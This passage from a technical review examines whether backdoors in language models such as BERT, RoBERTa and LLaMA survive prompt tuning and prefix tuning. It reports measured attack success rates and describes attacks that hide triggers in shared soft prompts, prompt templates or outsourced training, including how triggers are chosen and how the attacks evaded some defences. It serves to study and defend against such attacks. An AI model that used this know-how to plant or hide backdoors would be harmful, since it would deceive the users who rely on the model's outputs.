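The *Atlas* also leaves open how prompt tuning and P-tuning v2 relate in models like BERT and RoBERTa, which most of the backdoor experiments used. In a generative model like GPT-2, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the vectors of a soft prompt at the start are the same for all inputs in every layer, like those of a trained prefix. In BERT and RoBERTa, every token attends to every other, so after the first layer the soft prompt's vectors contain information from the text, including any trigger. The prompt's contribution therefore varies with the input and could strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

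Some newer methods do not have this limit, even in the first layer. *ADePT* (2025), a variant of prompt tuning, also trains a small feed-forward network, which lets it change the relative attention between text tokens and add a contribution that depends on the input. The argument therefore applies only to plain soft prompts and prefixes.

### Prefix length and text length

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes that fixed attention patterns explain the poor results of prefix tuning on modern models. The team tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with prefixes of 32 vectors and plotted the attention between real tokens in the last layer, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest. The pattern had changed considerably, though the plots cover only one text from each of two datasets. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows such changes above the lowest layer, and shows that they happen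 in models people use.

The team also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 before and after tuning. Their measure is 1 if the vectors for different texts keep the same relative arrangement.

| Method | Similarity to the untuned model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
| Prefix tuning, 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix tuning, 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix tuning, 64 vectors | 0.796 |

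Prefix tuning changed the model's internal vectors far more than LoRA did, even though it left every weight unchanged. This is the best reason not to treat frozen weights as proof that the trigger's effect stays the same. But much of this change seems to harm the model in general, and removing a backdoor is of little use to the user if the model no longer works properly. With one training example per class, prefix tuning on LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 61.3% on DBPedia, compared with 90.1% for LoRA.

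They themselves attribute the poor results to a trade-off between the prefix and the text. They rewrite the output of attention in the form derived above, where the prefix's contribution depends on the query. (The printed formula for $\alpha$ leaves out $S$, which would make $\alpha$ always 1, but their unsimplified equation includes it.) The prefix overwhelms the text's content when it is long compared with the text, and has little effect when the text is long.

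If all $m$ prefix vectors and $n$ text tokens have equal scores, $\alpha=m/(m+n)$, so the prefix's share of attention falls as the text gets longer. A prefix of 32 vectors gets half the attention in a text of 32 tokens but only 9% in a text of 320. For ten prefix vectors to reach the earlier example's $\alpha=0.75$ in a text of 100 tokens, each would need a score 30 times the average token's. Because the scores are exponentials, that is a difference of only 3.4 in $q\cdot p_i/\sqrt d$, so it is possible.

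A prompt that suppressed a trigger in short reviews might fail in long emails, and a spammer could exploit this by making the email longer. But the extra text would compete for attention with the trigger as well as the prompt, so it would help the spammer only if the model attended to the trigger much more than to other words.

A prefix whose contribution depends on the query could treat triggered and clean texts differently, instead of giving both the same constant push. In practice, ordinary prefixes seem to do little of this. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that a prefix's effects in the final attention layer were concentrated in a few directions. The paper's own method, which moves the trained part outside the attention formula, spread them much more widely.

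### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question from the model's predictions instead of its layers. They treat a pretrained model as an approximate Bayesian predictor. It has seen data from many tasks $\tau$, and it predicts the next token by averaging over them:

$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau .$$

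A prompt is extra evidence at the start of the sequence. It shifts the weights $P(\tau\mid x_{<n})$ towards some tasks without changing the tasks themselves.

Researchers trained small neural networks on sequences of flips from coins with random biases, then tuned prompts for a single coin that lands on one side 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, which no sequence of six real tokens could do. When each sequence was equally likely to come from a 20% coin or an 80% coin, no prompt reached the optimum, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning did, as did LoRA on the transformer. In theory, a prompt also can't teach the model a task that differs substantially from everything in pretraining.

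Genewein and colleagues did not study backdoors, but their framework makes the problem easy to describe. Let $\tau_1$ be film-review classification with a working trigger and $\tau_0$ the same task with a trigger that does nothing. Clean examples $D$ are equally probable under both, so

$$\frac{P(\tau_1\mid D)}{P(\tau_0\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\tau_1)}{P(D\mid\tau_0)}\cdot\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_0)}=\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_0)} .$$

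Clean examples, however many, do not change the probability that an ideal predictor assigns to the trigger working. If the attacker trained the trigger to work in every context, $P(\tau_0)$, the probability that the trigger has no effect, is close to zero, so ordinary prompts would have almost no trigger-ignoring behavior to select.

Real models do not behave quite like this. Mo and colleagues weakened Llama-2's backdoors by putting clean examples in its prompt, even though the examples contained no information about the trigger.

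Soft prompts fit the theory even less well, because they can put the network into states it never reached in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues say the limits of this are unclear, though the theory does predict the failure on the two-coin mixture for ordinary prompts.

### Proofs that prompts can approximate almost anything

Other work seems to contradict these limits. Wang and colleagues proved that for any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class (those whose output cannot change too fast as the input changes) given the right soft prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that much smaller models suffice. A single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function of one input vector, and for functions of whole sequences, the number of layers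 needs to grow only linearly with sequence length. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

These theorems show that some transformer can be prompted to compute any function, including one that ignores the trigger, but a user with a poisoned RoBERTa has a different transformer. The proof by Wang and colleagues divides the possible functions into a finite list, assigns each one a prompt as its index number, and builds a network that looks up the function and computes it. There is no reason to expect pretraining on text to produce such a network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves its result with short prompts, but only by replacing an activation function in a specially built eight-layer model.

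Prompts are more limited when the network is given. Under mild assumptions about a given single-layer transformer's weights, Wang and colleagues also constructed simple datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved for arbitrary transformers that the number of new input-output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. Each transformer also has a maximum number of pairs that a prompt of any length can store. To show how far some universality proofs are from practice, Meyer and colleagues calculated that one construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ neurons to store two pairs.

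Limits on how much a prompt can store may not matter much for suppressing a backdoor, though. The prompt only has to stop the trigger from overriding what the model can already do, not teach the model about film reviews.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They proved that almost every network with one attention layer and random weights can approximate any function in a broad class if it has the right soft prompt. The construction is the attention formula with $\alpha$ pushed close to 1 and a contribution that depends strongly on the query:

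$$b(x)\approx\frac{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)} .$$

Each prompt vector stores one input $x_i$ with its desired answer $y_i$, and $h$ sets how close a new input $x$ must be to count as similar. The network returns an average of the stored answers, weighted toward the nearest inputs. The prompt's effect therefore varies with the input, so even in a single head a prompt can do more than the constant push in the earlier example.

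The theorem may require a very long prompt. For the smoothest functions it covers, on inputs that vary in ten dimensions, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$ with the number $n$ of prompt vectors, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors. The network is also much simpler than a language model. It reads a single input vector and lacks the connection that carries the input around the attention layer in real transformers. So the theorem doesn't establish that a suppressing prompt exists for any particular poisoned model. Better evidence that such prompts can exist comes from PromptFix, a defence that trains prompts specifically to counteract a backdoor and has found some that do.

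### Whether clean training finds a suppressing prompt

Even if a prompt that suppresses the trigger exists, the user's training may not find it, because the loss on clean data doesn't distinguish it from a prompt that leaves the trigger working. To suppress a trigger with Hsu and Lai's construction, for example, the user would have to store triggered inputs with their correct answers, and a user who had those would already know the trigger.

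A prompt with just two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows what clean training does instead. Suppose the clean loss depends only on $a$, and the margin of a triggered positive review is

$$-6+2b+ca .$$

If $c=0$, any prompt with $b$ greater than 3 suppresses the trigger without reducing clean accuracy. But the gradient of the clean loss with respect to $b$ is zero, so training does not change $b$. If $b$ starts at zero, the margin stays at −6.

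If $c$ is not zero, training changes the trigger's effect as a side effect of fitting the clean data. If training moves $a$ from 0 to 2, the margin rises to +1 when $c=3.5$, and the backdoor stops working, but it falls to −13 when $c=-3.5$, and the backdoor gets stronger. The clean loss is the same in both cases. In a real model, the effect would depend on the backdoor, the task, the form of the prompt and its random starting point, so two users with the same poisoned backbone could get different results.

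*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) analyses a one-layer model in which only some tokens of each input matter for the answer. It proves that, early in training, gradient descent learns a prompt that attends to those tokens. With such a prompt, the model might ignore a trigger that resembled an irrelevant token. But the proof assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Triggered text breaks that assumption, and attackers design triggers to look as relevant to the model as possible.

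A trained prefix may achieve very little on a network with random weights, even when those weights allow a great deal in principle. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a GPT-2 with random weights to recover linguistic properties of text. The prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common label, which a constant push can achieve. This result doesn't conflict with Hsu and Lai's theorem, which covers a simpler kind of network.

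Genewein and colleagues' soft prompts worked better on coin flips. On an untrained transformer, they came close to the optimum for sequences of up to 50 flips, but performance quickly got worse on longer ones. On a pretrained transformer tuned to a single coin, performance dropped only slightly, even at 200 flips. The training loss covered only the first 50 flips in both cases, so how well the prompt worked on longer sequences depended on what the frozen weights already did. Triggered text is also outside the user's training data, and on that text a poisoned backbone does what the attacker trained it to do.

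## Measured survival under full fine-tuning, prompt tuning and prefix tuning

In theory, a trigger will probably keep working after a user trains a prompt on a frozen backbone. Two studies provide most of the measurements. Zhao and colleagues planted task-specific backdoors and compared full fine-tuning with methods that train few parameters. Wei and colleagues planted task-agnostic backdoors and focused on users who train only a prompt or prefix.

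### One poisoned model, five ways to adapt it

Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B with 800 to 1,500 examples containing a trigger. They added the trigger only to texts that already had the target label, so they didn't have to change any labels. The trigger was the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" or a particular sentence structure. Before the user's training, every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

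They then adapted each poisoned model on clean data. In the main setting, the attacker poisoned the model using IMDb reviews, and the user trained on SST-2. The soft prompts and prefixes had four or five vectors. The comparison also included LoRA. The table gives the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label.

| Backbone and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
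|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 98.78% | 99.30% | 98.31% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 99.78% | 99.26% | 95.85% |
| BERT, structure | 67.88% | 79.32% | 91.32% | 88.03% | 80.78% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 100% | 99.96% | 43.78% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 97.76% | 98.64% | 66.30% |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.45% | 71.10% | 80.60% | 72.71% | 66.41% |
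| LLaMA, word | 33.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA, structure | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% | 87.02% | not tested |

Full fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success rate in every row. Prompt tuning barely weakened the word and sentence triggers on any of the three backbones. A user could not have detected the backdoor from clean accuracy. With the word trigger in RoBERTa, clean accuracy was 95.42% after full fine-tuning, which mostly removed the backdoor, and 94.03% after prompt tuning, which left it fully intact.

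The structural trigger had lower success rates than the others under most of the methods that train few parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same structure may occur in the user's own data. If so, positive reviews with that structure would train the prompt against the backdoor, whereas reviews containing "mn" would almost never appear. The structural trigger's success rates are also harder to interpret, because rewriting a review can change its meaning enough to mislead even a clean model, and the study gives no rates for clean models.

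### Full fine-tuning is not a reliable remedy

Full fine-tuning was less effective against the backdoors when the attacker had the user's own dataset. On SST-2, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked on 99.67% of texts after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.19% when the attacker had used IMDb. The structural trigger worked on 92.30%, but the rare word did not benefit in the same way and worked on 35.97%.

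On CR, a collection of product reviews, LLaMA's backdoors survived full fine-tuning even when the attacker had only film reviews. The attack success rates were 99.58% for the word trigger, 90.23% for the sentence trigger and 90.85% for the structure trigger. CR is a small dataset, so the user may have trained the model too little to weaken the backdoors.

Even models of the same design gave very different results. After full fine-tuning on SST-2, the word trigger still worked on 98.57% of texts in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained for conversation, compared with 33.66% in LLaMA and 32.78% in MPT-7B, another model of that size. When Zhao and colleagues put both the word trigger and the sentence trigger into BERT, 94.61% of attacks succeeded after full fine-tuning, well above the rate for either trigger alone.

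The study's results on CoLA, the grammar task, are probably weak evidence that backdoors survive full fine-tuning, even though they look like its clearest failure. After full fine-tuning, the word and sentence triggers produced the attacker's label at least 98.3% of the time on all three backbones. However, the attacker's label was class 0, which in CoLA means "unacceptable". Putting "mn" or an unrelated sentence into a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so a clean model should often give the same label. The structural trigger leaves the sentence more or less grammatical, and its success rates in the proxy-data setting were only 23.99% on BERT and 30.23% on RoBERTa. This is what one would expect if the other two triggers owed much of their success to bad grammar.

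AG News provides better evidence that the main finding holds for more than two classes. With BERT and an attacker who had the same dataset, the word trigger produced the intended label on 45.65% of texts after full fine-tuning and on at least 99.47% after each of the other four methods. Results for the sentence trigger were almost the same, but the structural trigger still produced the intended label on 94.57% of texts after full fine-tuning.

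### Backdoors planted without knowing the task

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knows neither the task nor the user's data, which makes the attack harder. They poisoned the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa with six triggers per model. They then trained prompts for six tasks: RTE, BoolQ, AG News, Yelp reviews on a five-star scale, and spam detection in Enron emails and in text messages.

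The attack used against P-tuning was BToP, which targets the blank. The attacks used against P-tuning v2 were NeuBA and POR, which target the start token. An attack counted as successful if any of the six triggers led to any wrong class. The next table shows the average result over the four backbones, with the lowest in brackets.

| Task | BToP, P-tuning | NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | POR, P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
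| RTE | 100% (100%) | 77.3% (11.1%) | 99.6% (99.0%) |
| BoolQ | 99.9% (99.9%) | 60.7% (19.7%) | 98.2% (92.9%) |
| AG News | 99.9% (99.7%) | 99.9% (99.9%) | 93.0% (74.0%) |
| Yelp | 99.4% (99.3%) | 69.4% (16.6%) | 68.4% (18.8%) |
| Enron spam | 86.4% (76.3%) | 34.0% (13.1%) | 73.2% (26.6%) |
| Text-message spam | 99.9% (99.9%) | 90.4% (67.1%) | 58.1% (21.6%) |

The success rate was above 99% in 20 of the 24 combinations with P-tuning, but in only 19 of the 48 with P-tuning v2. All four exceptions with P-tuning were on Enron emails. The length of the emails may be one reason, since a single trigger makes up a smaller share of a longer text. The triggers may also not have been rare enough. They included "cf" and "mm", and Enron was a gas trader, whose staff may well have written "cf" for cubic feet and "mm" for million.

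Some of the lower figures may come from triggers that still worked but all led to the same class. On a balanced task with $C$ classes, six perfectly reliable triggers that all produce one class would score

$$\frac{C-1}{C},$$

because they cannot cause an error on texts that belong to that class anyway. This is 50% for two classes, 75% for AG News and 80% for Yelp. POR scored 74.0% on AG News with BERT-large, and NeuBA scored 81.0% and 82.6% on Yelp with the two BERT models. The resemblance doesn't prove that those backdoors were intact, but it does mean that "74% survival" could describe a trigger that never failed.

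The text-message task shows what such a figure can hide. POR succeeded on only 21.6% of messages with BERT-large. Wei and colleagues also report the average of the separate rates for spam and legitimate messages, which was 52.4%. About 13% of the messages are spam, so if $s$ is the success rate on spam and $a$ the rate on legitimate messages,

$$0.87a+0.13s\approx 21.6,\qquad \frac{a+s}{2}\approx 52.4 .$$

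Solving these gives roughly 11% for legitimate messages and 94% for spam. That would be good enough for an attacker who wants to get spam through the filter.

The 11.1% for NeuBA on RTE is different because RTE has two roughly balanced classes, so even triggers that all led to one class should have scored far higher. Wei and colleagues describe this case as a complete failure of the attack, and found that the outputs for triggered and clean texts overlapped. This may not be forgetting, though, because NeuBA did not train properly on some of their other backbones and may never have worked well on this one.

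### Training-set size and named entities

Wei and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt-tuning in one experiment, using POR, RoBERTa-base and AG News. As the user's training set grew, the attack success rate fell gradually after fine-tuning but stayed high after prompt-tuning. When they plotted the output vectors for a training set of 6,000 texts, the prompt-tuned model's vectors lay close to the target vector and the fine-tuned model's lay far away.

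This agrees with a result the paper cites from Shen and colleagues, who found that triggers became much less effective once the user fine-tuned on more than 32,000 examples. But the direct comparison covers only one attack on one task, so it doesn't establish that more data never weakens a trigger on a frozen backbone.

They also tested P-tuning v2 on finding names in text, using the version of POR that attacks every token. Performance on this task is usually given as an F1 score, which falls if the model misses names or invents them. The trigger reduced the score from between 83 and 89 to 3.1 or less in seven of eight tests, and to 11.8 in the other. Yet the attack success rates were only between 50.9% and 99.5%. With BERT-base on the OntoNotes dataset, the trigger made the model useless for finding names, reducing the F1 score from 84.08 to 0.09, but the measured success rate was only 50.93%.

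### Does prefix tuning weaken backdoors more?

Both studies found lower success rates with P-tuning v2 than with P-tuning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters that P-tuning v2 trains. On RoBERTa, the average success rate over the three triggers was 90.43% with P-tuning and 58.83% with P-tuning v2.

BERT also showed a difference between prompt tuning and P-tuning v2, but its size varied. The gap was almost zero for the word trigger on SST-2 and large for the sentence trigger on CR, where the rates were 95.22% and 31.18%. Which data the attacker had matters more. The table averages Zhao and colleagues' results for BERT and RoBERTa over the three triggers on SST-2 and CR.

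| Attacker's data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar dataset | 50.4% | 92.0% | 95.3% | 89.6% | 74.2% |
| The user's dataset | 64.3% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

P-tuning v2 weakened the backdoor by 21 percentage points more than prompt tuning did when the attacker had to use a substitute dataset. The difference almost disappeared when the attacker had the user's data. Training capacity was much the same in both settings, so it cannot explain this change on its own.

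Other results count against a simple rule that more parameters mean more forgetting. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of vectors in P-tuning v1, and separately the size of its auxiliary network, the attack success rate stayed stable. Of the settings they examined, only the learning rate seemed to matter much.

The backdoors survived better with LoRA than with prefix tuning, even though LoRA would usually train more parameters. In its usual form, LoRA changes two matrices per layer, which at the rank of 8 used here would mean training 786,432 parameters in RoBERTa-large. A prefix of five vectors contains 245,760. This comparison is rough because some versions of prefix tuning generate the prefix with an auxiliary network, which can have millions of parameters of its own.

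Wei and colleagues also used prefixes of very different lengths. On RoBERTa-large, the prefix had 128 vectors for RTE and only 8 for BoolQ. NeuBA succeeded 98.25% of the time with the long prefix and 25.50% with the short one, while POR succeeded 100% and 92.88% of the time. The tasks differ, so this is not a controlled test, but both attacks succeeded more often with the longer prefix, which is the opposite of what the parameter explanation predicts. One name-finding test used a prefix of 144 vectors, about 7 million trained numbers, and the trigger still destroyed the model's performance.

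The comparison of P-tuning and P-tuning v2 is inconclusive because each method faced a different attack. The methods also produced their answers differently, since P-tuning used fixed label words and P-tuning v2 trained a new head. On AG News with RoBERTa-large, P-tuning v2 was also trained more intensively, for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 10 epochs at 0.0001 for P-tuning.

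Models sometimes learned very little from P-tuning. With clean backbones, accuracy was only 55.0% on RTE with BERT-base. On BoolQ, it was about 62% with three of the four backbones, which is what a model gets by always answering "yes". A backdoor's survival is less impressive if the prompt barely changed the model, but this can't explain all the results. On AG News, P-tuning reached 88% to 90% accuracy with clean backbones, and BToP still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time.

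A side experiment by Wei and colleagues seems to provide the missing comparison, but they may have misreported the tuning method for BToP. While testing their defence, they attacked RoBERTa-base with POR and BToP on AG News, and reported that the user's method was P-tuning v2 for both attacks. Both reached 100% success at the settings that interfered least with the backdoor. However, the BToP models were 88% accurate, which matches the earlier P-tuning runs rather than the 92% to 93% typical of P-tuning v2.

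The study by Zhao and colleagues still shows a real difference, but only when the attacker's data did not match the user's. A plausible reason is that a backdoor learned from substitute data is less firmly tied to the user's task, and vectors at every layer can disturb it at more points than vectors at the input can. One could test this by keeping the attack, the head and the training schedule fixed while separately varying the length of the prefix and the number of layers it is applied to.

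### Why BToP looked strong in one study and weak in another

BToP succeeded on almost every text in experiments by Xu et al. and by Wei et al., but did much worse when Mei et al. compared it with their own attack, NOTABLE.

The gap was widest on BoolQ, where BToP averaged 99.9% in Wei and colleagues' tests. In Mei and colleagues' tests, it reached 80.1% with manual prompts and 15.3% with searched ones.

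Freezing the weights might explain the gap on BoolQ, since Wei and colleagues froze the backbone and Mei and colleagues retrained it. But Xu and colleagues also retrained all the weights, and their results were just as high as those with a frozen backbone. Their users had only 16 to 64 examples per class, so freezing might still matter with thousands of examples.

The prompts differed as well. Mei and colleagues argue that BToP works only if the user adopts the manual prompt that the attacker intended. This seems too strong, because BToP still worked in Wei and colleagues' experiments, where users trained the prompt's vectors on their own data. But these prompts started from handwritten templates and kept handwritten label words such as "Yes" and "No", so a change of label words could still explain why BToP was less effective with searched prompts.

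Mei and colleagues used a stricter definition of success, counting only the intended answer, which probably explains part of the gap. But the fall from 80.1% to 15.3% happened within their study, so neither this definition nor the retrained weights can be its only cause. Repeating the test with searched prompts on a frozen backbone would show how much freezing matters.

### How far this applies to current models

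The language models in these two studies have at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest were released in 2023. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of tests on much larger models as a limitation. Almost all the tests are on classification, whereas many current models write long answers or carry out tasks.

The available trend for prompt tuning gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer. On SST-2 and CR, the word and sentence triggers succeeded on 100% of texts in LLaMA after both prompt tuning and P-tuning v1, whichever dataset the attacker had. In BERT and RoBERTa, the rates were sometimes much lower. One reason may be that LLaMA, like most current generative models, reads from left to right, so a trigger can't alter the vectors of a soft prompt placed before it.

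Prefix tuning is harder to judge because Zhao and colleagues did not run P-tuning v2 on LLaMA, and Wei and colleagues tested attacks only on versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Their results can't show whether the extra weakening seen with RoBERTa also occurs in a large generative model.

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on image classifiers. The user adapts the classifier with a visual prompt, a trained border of pixels around each picture, while the classifier stays frozen. The attacker poisons the classifier beforehand, alternating between training a practice prompt and poisoning the model. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 98.66% of images, compared with 12.44% for a clean classifier. It also worked on 97.28% of images in a smaller model, ResNet18, when the user trained a patch instead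 of a border. Without any prompt, the trigger had no measurable effect on the original task, so testing the downloaded model would not reveal the backdoor. This differs from the survival of an ordinary backdoor because the attacker prepared for the user's prompt. The attacker also has to know the user's task, and the attack may work less well if the user doesn't follow the supplied scheme for matching the classifier's original classes to the new ones.

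## Attacks that place the backdoor in the prompt or plan for its training

Some attackers poison the prompt and leave the backbone clean. Others poison a model while training it for a customer, or plant a backdoor in a backbone that is designed around the training they expect the user to do. To remove the backdoor, the user has to discard whichever parts are poisoned.

### Poison in a shared prompt

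Soft prompts are small files that are easy to share. OpenPrompt, a toolkit from Tsinghua University, lets users load prompts that others have trained. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for this setting in *PPT*. The attacker takes a clean, frozen backbone, trains a soft prompt that does the advertised task but also ties a trigger to a label, and uploads the prompt. The user's model has a backdoor only while this prompt is loaded.

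With $P$ for the prompt and $f$ for the frozen model, the attacker's objective is

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\;\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\,\mathcal L\big(f(x;P),y\big)+\mathbb E_{\text{poisoned}}\,\mathbf 1\big[f(x\oplus t;P)\neq y_t\big].$$

The second term is the share of triggered texts that do not get the attacker's label $y_t$. A count has no useful gradient, so in practice the training is ordinary supervised learning on a mixture of clean and triggered texts.

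This loss rewards a response to the trigger, which a user's loss on clean data does not, and a prompt has more than enough capacity to learn that response. The experiments used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with 20 prompt vectors, or 15,360 trained numbers. The trigger "cf" produced the attacker's label on at least 99.19% of texts in each of the eight tasks. On SST-2, a single vector was enough for a 99% success rate. The results also show that a prompt can make a frozen model treat texts containing one rare word differently from all others, which a prompt would also have to do to suppress a backdoor.

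Clean accuracy usually stayed within about a point of a clean prompt's, but T5 fell from 92.5% to 81.4% on QNLI and from 76.5% to 70.8% on RTE. Du, Zhao and their co-authors also put five backdoors into one prompt for SST-5, one for each class. All five worked more than 99% of the time on average. BERT kept its accuracy on the original task and RoBERTa roughly did, but T5's dropped from 55.1% to 42.0%, although Du, Zhao and their co-authors conclude that the backdoors did no damage to the task.

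Attacks on longer prompts needed less poisoned data. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the attack on RoBERTa succeeded 11.4% of the time when the prompt had 20 vectors and 81.5% of the time when it had 50.

The attacker may not have the user's data, so the team also trained prompts on one dataset and used them on another. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate.

| Prompt trained on → used on | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
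|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 67.9% / 73.1% | 83.6% / 31.1% | 86.6% / 97.6% |
| Twitter → OffensEval (both abusive tweets) | 82.3% / 99.8% | 80.3% / 100% | 82.6% / 100% |
| Enron → Lingspam (both spam) | 51.5% / 100% | 54.0% / 99.2% | 75.7% / 100% |
| SST-2 → Lingspam | 30.5% / 83.2% | 18.1% / 97.9% | 19.1% / 100% |

The high success rates in the last row are less alarming than they look. An accuracy of 18% on a two-class task suggests that the model gives nearly every email the same wrong label, so the trigger may have had little left to change. No user would keep a prompt that inaccurate. The tweets are the clearest case of a prompt that carries the backdoor and is still accurate enough on new data for someone to use.

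Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, extended the idea to larger models and to prompts made of real words. They also optimized the trigger together with the prompt, which gives a two-level problem:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\mathcal L_b\big(P^*(t),t\big),\qquad P^*(t)=\arg\min_P\mathcal L_p(P,t).$$

The attack solves two nested optimization problems. The inner one trains the prompt on the task, with 5% of the examples poisoned, and the outer one searches for the trigger that best activates the backdoor in the resulting prompt. The backbones were BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, all frozen. Across six tasks, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time with prompt tuning and P-tuning v2, and at least 90% of the time with prompts made of four real words. With P-tuning v2 on LLaMA-7B, it succeeded 100% of the time on all six tasks. A trained prefix can therefore carry a backdoor in a 7B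 generative model, but these results don't show whether a backdoor already in the backbone would survive prefix tuning.

Yao and colleagues count their attack as successful when the trigger makes the model predict one of a set of target words. They chose words that the model already found likely at the blank but that were not label words for any class, so success here is not the same as making a classifier choose a particular wrong class. The real-word prompts were also sometimes poor at their main task. On MNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, LLaMA's accuracy was only 46.5% while the attack succeeded 93.2% of the time.

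### Poison added during someone else's training

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, consider a customer who uploads a few examples to an AI service and pays it to train a prompt-based model. The service starts from a clean backbone, adds the backdoor during training and returns the finished model. The objective is the usual sum of a loss on clean texts and a loss on triggered ones, but the trained parameters are

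$$\theta=(\theta_{\text{prompt}},\,\theta_{\text{PLM}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{PLM}}$ stands for the backbone's weights. Despite its name, BadPrompt therefore doesn't keep the poison in the prompt alone, and the backbone is not frozen.

Small training sets make these attacks difficult. With 16 examples per class, a two-class task has only 32 examples, and a few poisoned ones can ruin the model. Cai and colleagues adapted two older attacks to this setting, and both had high success rates but left clean accuracy at around 50% on the two-class tasks.

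BadPrompt reduces the damage by choosing triggers that suit the task. It takes groups of words from examples of the target class and keeps those that a clean model assigns to that class most confidently. It then discards candidates that resemble the other classes. With $h_i$ for the clean model's internal vector for candidate $i$, the measure of resemblance is

$$\gamma_i=\cos\Big(h_i,\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_{nt}|}\sum_{x_j\in\mathcal D_{nt}}h_j\Big),$$

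where $\mathcal D_{nt}$ contains the examples of the other classes. A small trainable component then picks the best of the remaining triggers for each text, so different texts can get different triggers.

The tests used RoBERTa-large with P-tuning and with DART, another method that trains a prompt. With P-tuning, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.2% and the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. On TREC, the figures were 86.0% and 90.4%. Two poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 97% on three of the five datasets.

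Filtering the candidates mattered a great deal for stealth. Without it, clean accuracy on SST-2 with P-tuning was only 77.9%. Choosing a trigger for each text, instead of always using the top-ranked one, helped less consistently. With DART, it raised the success rate from 72.0% to 97.1% on MR, a set of film reviews, but made almost no difference on SST-2.

Some of BadPrompt's success may not depend on a backdoor. Its triggers are words that a clean model already associates with the target class, so inserting them into a negative review might get it classified as positive even without poisoned weights, much as AToP's phrases do. Running the same triggers on a clean and a poisoned model, as Zeng and colleagues do, would separate this effect from the backdoor's.

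*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents ProAttack, which uses the template itself as the trigger. ProAttack gives one template to some training examples of the target class and a different template to all the others, and every example keeps its correct label. Suppose the data contain 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and 200 of the positive ones get the special template. All reviews with that template are positive, while only 800 of the other 1,800 are. A model trained on these data can learn to answer "positive" from the template alone. The loss is again the sum of the errors on the two groups. Training updates the backbone's weights, so it is not frozen here either.

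With the full SST-2, AG News and OLID (a set of offensive tweets) datasets, ProAttack succeeded on at least 99% of texts for both sizes of BERT and hardly changed clean accuracy. With 16 to 24 examples per class, its success rates ranged from 83.5% to 100% across five tasks and four models, including GPT-Neo 1.3B.

The attack was much less stealthy with so few examples. On SST-2 with BERT-large, increasing the number of poisoned examples from two to ten raised the success rate from 12.8% to 99.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.3% to 80.4%. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy on the same task was 87.9% for a clean prompt-based model and 74.3% for the poisoned one. Zhao, Wen and their co-authors emphasize that the poisoned models often beat ordinary fine-tuning without a prompt. That is true, but a user of prompts would compare them with clean prompt-based models.

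They also report that ProAttack evades two defences, but the results only partly support this. On SST-2, the defence that rewrites the input in another sentence structure cut the attack's success rate to 41.2% with BERT-base and 31.9% with BERT-large, though clean accuracy dropped to between 75% and 77%. The other defence, ONION, left the success rate at 75.0% and 81.4% on the same two models. On OLID, neither defence brought it below 97%.

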